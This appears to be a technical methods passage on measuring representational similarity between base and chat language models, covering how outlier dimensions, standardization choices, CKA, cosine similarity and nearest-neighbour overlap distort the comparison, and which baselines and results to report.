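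Held-out prompts don't remove every bias. If chat training moved activations slightly in every direction, the directions that changed most would still show more change than average on new data. Repeating the comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension shows how much the models differ in general. Ideally, the random subspaces should also hold about as much variance as the chosen one, because a direction with little variance is more sensitive to noise.

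In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a random subspace can be too easy a baseline in the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four subject areas. The average overlap between these subspaces, measured by the squared cosines of the principal angles, was 0.513. This was 657 times the overlap for random subspaces, which would be 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

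But when Nadaf replaced the persona prompts with ones about writing style, the overlap was even higher, at 0.801. Almost any consistent contrast between prompts would produce an overlap far above the random floor, so the 657 figure is weak evidence of anything specific to personas. Nadaf then compared the persona and style subspaces directly and found an overlap of only 0.182, which is better evidence that they are distinct.

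The same control would work for a base model and its chat version. Along with the refusal directions, researchers could compare directions for an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal requests, using the same layer, template and number of prompts. If the cosine were 0.9 for formality and 0.2 for refusal, chat training would have changed the refusal direction in particular. If it were 0.2 for both, the cause could be the prompt format or a general shift in the activations.

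## Choosing a correction for a pair of models

The right correction depends on the distortion and the similarity measure. The table below assumes that the base and chat models share the distortion. The mean of cosines compares the two models' activations at each token and averages the results, while the cosine of means averages each model's activations first and then compares the averages. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each text's closest neighbours that are the same in both models.

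| Shared distortion | Mean of cosines | Cosine of means | CKA over tokens | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset at every token | Raises it | Raises it | No effect | Little effect |
| Dimension with high variance | Raises it | Raises it only if the dimension's mean is large | Raises it | Can raise it |
| Massive activation at the first token | Little effect | Can dominate it | Can dominate it | Little effect |
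| Few inputs compared with dimensions | No effect | No effect | Raises it | Raises the chance level slightly |

If only one model has the distortion, it usually lowers the score instead.

Constant offsets can be large in ordinary models. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters in Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. Centring is enough to correct this distortion, and CKA already includes it. A massive activation at the first token survives centring, so researchers have to leave that token out. They can either standardize or remove a high-variance dimension.

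With two models, they must also decide which one supplies the mean, the standard deviation and the list of outliers.

### Whose mean and standard deviation to use

Suppose one coordinate has the values 1, 3, 1 and 3 at four tokens in the base model, and chat training adds 3 to each. Standardization then gives different results depending on where the mean and standard deviation come from:

| Source of the statistics | Base model | Chat model |
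|---|---|---|
| No standardization | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 4, 6, 4, 6 |
| Each model separately | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Base model | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 4, 2, 4 |
| Both models together | −1.39, −0.28, −1.39, −0.28 | 0.28, 1.39, 0.28, 1.39 |

Standardizing each model separately erases the shift and makes the two models identical. Standardizing both with the base model's statistics keeps the shift at its full size of three standard deviations. Standardizing both with pooled statistics also keeps the shift but shrinks it to 1.66 standard deviations, because the shift itself increases the pooled standard deviation.

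Standardizing both models with the base model's statistics can greatly lower their cosine similarity. If chat training changes only the mean, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + q), where q is the average squared shift per coordinate, measured in base standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate gives 0.71, whereas standardizing each model with its own statistics would give 1.

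There is good evidence that such shifts carry information. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this average to the model's activations made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Subtracting each model's own mean would remove whatever part of that difference all tokens share. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the effect, so chat training on varied data may leave a weaker trace.

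CKA misses a constant shift whichever statistics researchers use, so a study that relies on it needs to report the size of the mean shift separately.

The choice of standard deviation matters for CKA as well as cosine. If chat training doubles the spread of a coordinate, dividing each model's values by that model's own standard deviation hides the change. In fine-tuning experiments by Rudman and colleagues, the variance of GPT-2's largest coordinate rose more than fivefold, which separate standardization would have hidden.

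For concept directions, though, the choice of standard deviations may make little difference. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions in base models with those in their distilled successors, which learned from another model's outputs. Switching from the base model's standard deviations to each model's own changed the cosine by at most 0.025, and by at most 0.013 in the layers the researchers had selected. Without scaling, the cosines were higher and unstable. Within a single model, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the subset of data, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. The result doesn't show which mean to subtract, since subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change these directions.

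The base model's statistics are usually the best default for a base and chat pair, because they describe the model before chat training. But standardizing with them exaggerates shifts in coordinates that barely varied in the base model. If a coordinate's standard deviation is 0.01 and chat training shifts it by 0.5, the standardized shift is 50. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this one coordinate would lower the cosine from 1 to about 0.79. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

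The statistics should also come from the same kind of token as the activations being compared. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends computing them on a sample with the same format and token position, excluding sink tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, one coordinate accounted for 32% of the variance at the request tokens, but this outlier was not a problem at the template token just before the reply, where refusal is easiest to measure. Standard deviations computed on the request tokens would therefore scale that coordinate wrongly at the template token.

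### Whose outliers to remove

A coordinate can be an outlier in the chat model but not in the base model. If researchers look for outliers only in the base model, they miss this coordinate. If they set each model's own outliers to zero, the coordinate becomes zero in the chat model but keeps its ordinary value in the base model, which adds an artificial difference. They can avoid both problems by finding the coordinates that are outliers in either model and removing them from both.

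*Latent-MOPD* (2026) selects outlier dimensions separately for each model. It compares a small reasoning model with six others and, before computing CKA, zeroes the 1% of dimensions with the largest average magnitude in each model and layer. This removes 15 dimensions per layer in the smaller models and 36 in the larger ones.

The lists of outlier dimensions will often be nearly the same for a base model and its chat version. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 1% of dimensions in R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, two models of the same lineage, and found that 14 of 15 matched (93%).

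Average magnitude is a sensible criterion for choosing which dimensions to drop when computing uncentred cosines, but less so for CKA. A coordinate that equals 50 at every token has a very large average magnitude but no effect on CKA, because centring removes it. If researchers drop a fixed number of dimensions, ranking them by variance prevents this coordinate from being dropped in place of one that affects CKA.

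Because removal hides any change within the outlier dimensions, researchers should also report a separate score for those dimensions.

### Why remove five dimensions?

Some researchers remove a fixed number of dimensions. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used CKA to measure how typos, random words and shuffled tokens change GPT-2's activations. They ranked dimensions by their variance on clean text and removed the top five from both the clean and the damaged activations. Using the clean-text ranking for both sets keeps their coordinates matched.

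Their method section cites Davari and colleagues for CKA's sensitivity to outliers but doesn't explain the number five. Davari and colleagues' experiments don't support a particular number either, because they moved whole inputs (rows of the activation matrix) rather than dimensions (columns).

The best support for removing five dimensions comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2 and three other small models. Five is therefore a reasonable choice for GPT-2, though their evidence concerns cosine similarity. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* also treats the top five dimensions as outliers, but limits their values to three standard deviations instead of removing them. Those five dimensions held between 4% and 31% of the variance in its models, averaging about 19%, so removing them would change some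 models much more than others.

CKA is especially sensitive to this because it squares variances. Suppose one coordinate holds a share p of the variance and has the same values in both models. The remaining variance spreads evenly over D directions and is unrelated between the models. Then

CKA = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/D)

With D = 50, the formula gives these values:

| Coordinate's share of the variance | Where that share occurs | CKA from this coordinate alone |
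|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lowest share in *Latent Performance Profiling* | 0.01 |
| 5% | Reblitz-Richardson's threshold for removal | 0.12 |
| 9% | Average in *Latent Performance Profiling* | 0.33 |
| 17% | Highest share in *Latent Performance Profiling* | 0.68 |
| 32% | Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson | 0.92 |
| 59% | Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson | 0.99 |

A coordinate with 9% of the variance would raise the cosine of centred activations to only about 0.09, but it could raise CKA to 0.33. A coordinate's share of the variance depends on the tokens as well as the model. In Parupudi's sentence vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, the largest coordinate accounted for only 15% of the variance.

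With a variance threshold, the number of dimensions removed depends on the model instead of being fixed in advance. As an alternative to standardization, Reblitz-Richardson removes every dimension that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. This rule removes nothing from OLMo-3-7B, where the largest dimension accounted for 1.4%.

Even so, no single rule is safe, because several coordinates can vary together. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective number of directions in which activations vary. It was 1.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, although the largest coordinate held only 59% of the variance. Several massive activations probably rise and fall together, forming one direction spread over a few coordinates. Removing only the largest coordinate would leave the rest of that direction in place. Standardization raised the effective number to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

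The number of principal components that Li and Subramani needed varied just as widely between models, from one or two to hundreds. Removing dimensions one at a time and plotting the score is more informative. If the curve levels off after three dimensions, removing five does no harm, but if it is still falling after fifty, removing only a few is not enough.

Standardization and removal can also lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction, and of control directions, lies in a subspace for moral concepts. After standardization, the figure was 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the controls. After removing the top dimensions, it was 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that neither correction can be trusted when they disagree like this, and that the measurement needs a different prompt format or token position.

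### Comparing nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids some of these problems because it uses only the order of similarities. Researchers run the same texts through both models and record one activation for each text, often at its last token. For every text, they find the k other texts with the most similar activations, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists.

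If the neighbour lists were random, their expected overlap would be k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of texts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used 10 neighbours and 2,048 texts, so its chance level was about 0.5%.

In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, matching layers had similar neighbours throughout the network on web text. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, the overlap was much lower in the late layers. Chat training had therefore changed how the late layers organize instructions.

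IFEval prompts may resemble one another more than random web pages do, in which case even a small change could reorder their neighbours and lower the overlap. But this would probably affect early layers too, and the overlap dropped in the late ones. The result also agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that base and chat predictions differ most at the start of a reply, which web text doesn't contain.

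Two models' neighbours can overlap for superficial reasons. Wolfram and Schein also gave models random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation. In early and late layers, a string's neighbours were generally strings with the same last few characters, so the neighbours overlapped across models. An overlap far above 0.5% therefore doesn't show that two models share anything meaningful.

A shared outlier dimension can also raise the overlap. In the earlier example, where a coordinate is +50 for half of the texts and −50 for the other half, each text's neighbours come from its own half in both models. If everything else is unrelated, the expected overlap doubles from 0.5% to 1%, which is still very low. A coordinate with many different values could raise it much more, because texts with nearly the same value would be neighbours in both models.

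The measure comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues reduce the influence of outliers by clipping activation values above the 95th percentile in magnitude. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, this affects about 200 of them, far more than the five that Chan and colleagues removed. However, clipping keeps each value's sign and reduces its magnitude only to the threshold, so it loses less information than removal.

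### When CKA and neighbours disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) analysed mathematically why neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree. Neighbour overlap depends only on which texts are closest to each text, while CKA also depends on how far apart all the texts are. If chat training stretched long distances more than short ones but kept their order, every text would keep the same neighbours, but CKA would fall.

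The opposite can also happen. Random changes to the distances reduce CKA only slightly when they are small compared with the overall spread of distances. If the standard deviation of the changes is σ and that of the distances is ς, CKA falls to about

1 / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

The effect on neighbours is much larger, because a small change can move a text across the boundary between the tenth and eleventh neighbour. The last column below estimates this for 10 neighbours among 2,048 texts, on the assumption that distances and changes both follow a bell curve:

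| Size of the changes (σ/ς) | CKA | Neighbours replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | About 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | About 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | About 49% |

A CKA of 0.96 could therefore accompany a change in nearly a third of each text's closest neighbours. This mismatch is separate from any inflation by outliers, so it would remain even after a perfect correction for them. Neighbour overlap is better for detecting small local changes, and CKA is better for checking whether the broad arrangement of texts is preserved.

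Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of texts. Ten neighbours are 5% of 200 texts but 0.5% of 2,000, so with the larger set the score measures agreement over much shorter distances. Scores from sets of different sizes are comparable only if the number of neighbours, k, grows in proportion to the number of texts, n, and even then only roughly.

### The closest before-and-after tests

No published study seems to report cosine similarity or CKA between a base model and its chat version both before and after removing outliers. Tang and colleagues' debiased scores mainly correct for a small number of inputs, and Kissane and colleagues measured SAE reconstruction with and without outlier tokens.

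*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tests centring on both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. In most cases, centring slightly improved the match between a model's word similarities and human judgments. But the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of model with each other.

Yang and colleagues come closest to this case, comparing Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the larger, chat-trained Qwen3-4B. They wanted to improve the small model by training it to imitate the large one's activations. Before this training, the middle layers already had a CKA of up to 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on 500 mathematics problems and the large one 82.9%. CKA was about equally high for almost any pairing of middle layers, so it couldn't be used to identify which layers corresponded.

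Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of dimensions with the largest average magnitude, 20 in the small model and 25 in the large one. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, as expected if the models process text in similar stages. The last layers had a corrected CKA of only 0.38. The study gives no corrected average for the middle layers, so it doesn't show how far their CKA fell from 0.99.

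Because the models have different widths, a fixed linear map first projected the small model's activations into the large model's space. The cosine similarity was 0.88 with all dimensions and 0.29 without the largest ones.

The cosine of 0.29 probably understates how similar the other dimensions are. Yang and colleagues fitted the map before removing the largest dimensions, which accounted for 43% of the map's squared size. The map also had only eight independent directions, so it could not have captured most of the remaining structure. A map fitted after the removal might have given a higher cosine.

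The dimensions came from an average over all tokens, which doesn't separate outliers that appear at most tokens from massive activations that appear at a few. Repeating the test without first tokens would show which kind caused the high scores.

These results show how strongly a few dimensions can inflate the similarity of two current models, but they don't measure how much a base model's similarity to its own chat version would fall after correction. A base model and its chat version share starting weights, so their remaining dimensions could be much more alike. R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, for example, had a CKA of 0.983 at matching layers, but Yang and colleagues report no corrected figure for that pair. The missing test would need only the two models' activations on the same text.

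Dimensions that inflate a score can still be useful for training. When Yang and colleagues left the largest dimensions out of the imitation target, the small model's final score on the mathematics problems fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. (Imitating all the layers throughout training had already made it worse than at the start.)

### What to report

A comparison of a base model and its chat version is much easier to interpret with these six results:

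| Result | How to obtain it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Use the same text, layer and tokens in both models | Allows comparison with earlier studies |
| Score without sink tokens | Keep these tokens in the input but leave their activations out of the calculation | A large change means that a few tokens controlled the raw score |
| Corrected scores | Standardize with the base model's statistics; separately, remove outliers found in either model | Disagreement between the two means that neither is reliable |
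| Floor | Pair each base activation with the chat activation for a different text | Shows how high unrelated inputs score |
| Ceiling | Train two chat versions from the same base model with different random seeds | Shows how much of the change varies by chance |
| Behavioural check | Compare the two models' outputs on the same text | Shows whether the score tracks differences that affect the output |

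Each corrected score needs its own floor, because a correction can lower both. For CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues give the average score after random shuffling as

√(PR_base × PR_chat) / (n − 1)

where PR is the effective number of directions in which each model's activations vary. With 200 texts and 50 directions in each model, the floor is 0.25. If a single massive token dominates both models, PR is close to 1 and the floor drops to about 0.005, so researchers need to leave sink tokens out of both the score and its floor. A score for two models from different families provides a second, stricter floor.

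The score and its floor also have to come from the same layer. Some studies report the highest score among all pairs of layers and subtract a floor calculated the same way. Shi, Han and colleagues found that this subtraction can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. A base model and its chat version have matching layers, so there is no need to search for the best pair.

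Identical models score 1, but repeating a training run from the same starting point does not give an identical model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data, and repeats some runs with other random seeds to see how much CKA varies by chance. Repeating chat training in the same way gives a ceiling for the score between the base and chat models. Suppose the standardized cosine is 0.96 between the base and chat models, and 0.97 between two chat versions with different seeds. Random variation from both runs contributes to the missing 0.03 in the second comparison, so one run accounts for about half of it, or 0.015. Chance alone would then lower the base and chat score to about 0.985, and the remaining drop to 0.96 is the consistent effect of chat training.

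Training a second chat version is expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one. Researchers who don't train one can still state that the ceiling is unknown.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to check a similarity measure against known differences. Researchers can test whether the measure tracks differences in the models' predictions, or whether it separates groups of models trained to differ, such as some trained on correct labels and some on random ones. For a base and chat pair, the simplest check is to measure how much the next-token predictions differ on each text. If the corrected similarity is no lower on the texts where predictions differ most, it is missing what matters to the output. The check can't locate the cause, because a difference in predictions can also come from the final step that turns activations into probabilities.

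A high similarity score can accompany a large change in behaviour. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained vision-language models to stop complying with harmful requests. Training one of them, LLaVA, only on text reduced the success rate of harmful image requests from 86% to 1%, but debiased CKA for the activations on those images was still 0.95.

Even a corrected similarity score can be a poor guide to ability. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the small Qwen model by different methods and compared their last layers with the large model's after removing the largest dimensions. The version that scored 59.0% on the mathematics problems had a lower CKA (0.546) than the version that scored 53.4% (0.570).

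Activations can also change without affecting the output. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* separates test examples by whether corrupted training data changed the model's prediction. Activations usually changed more when the prediction changed, but they also changed noticeably when it stayed the same.
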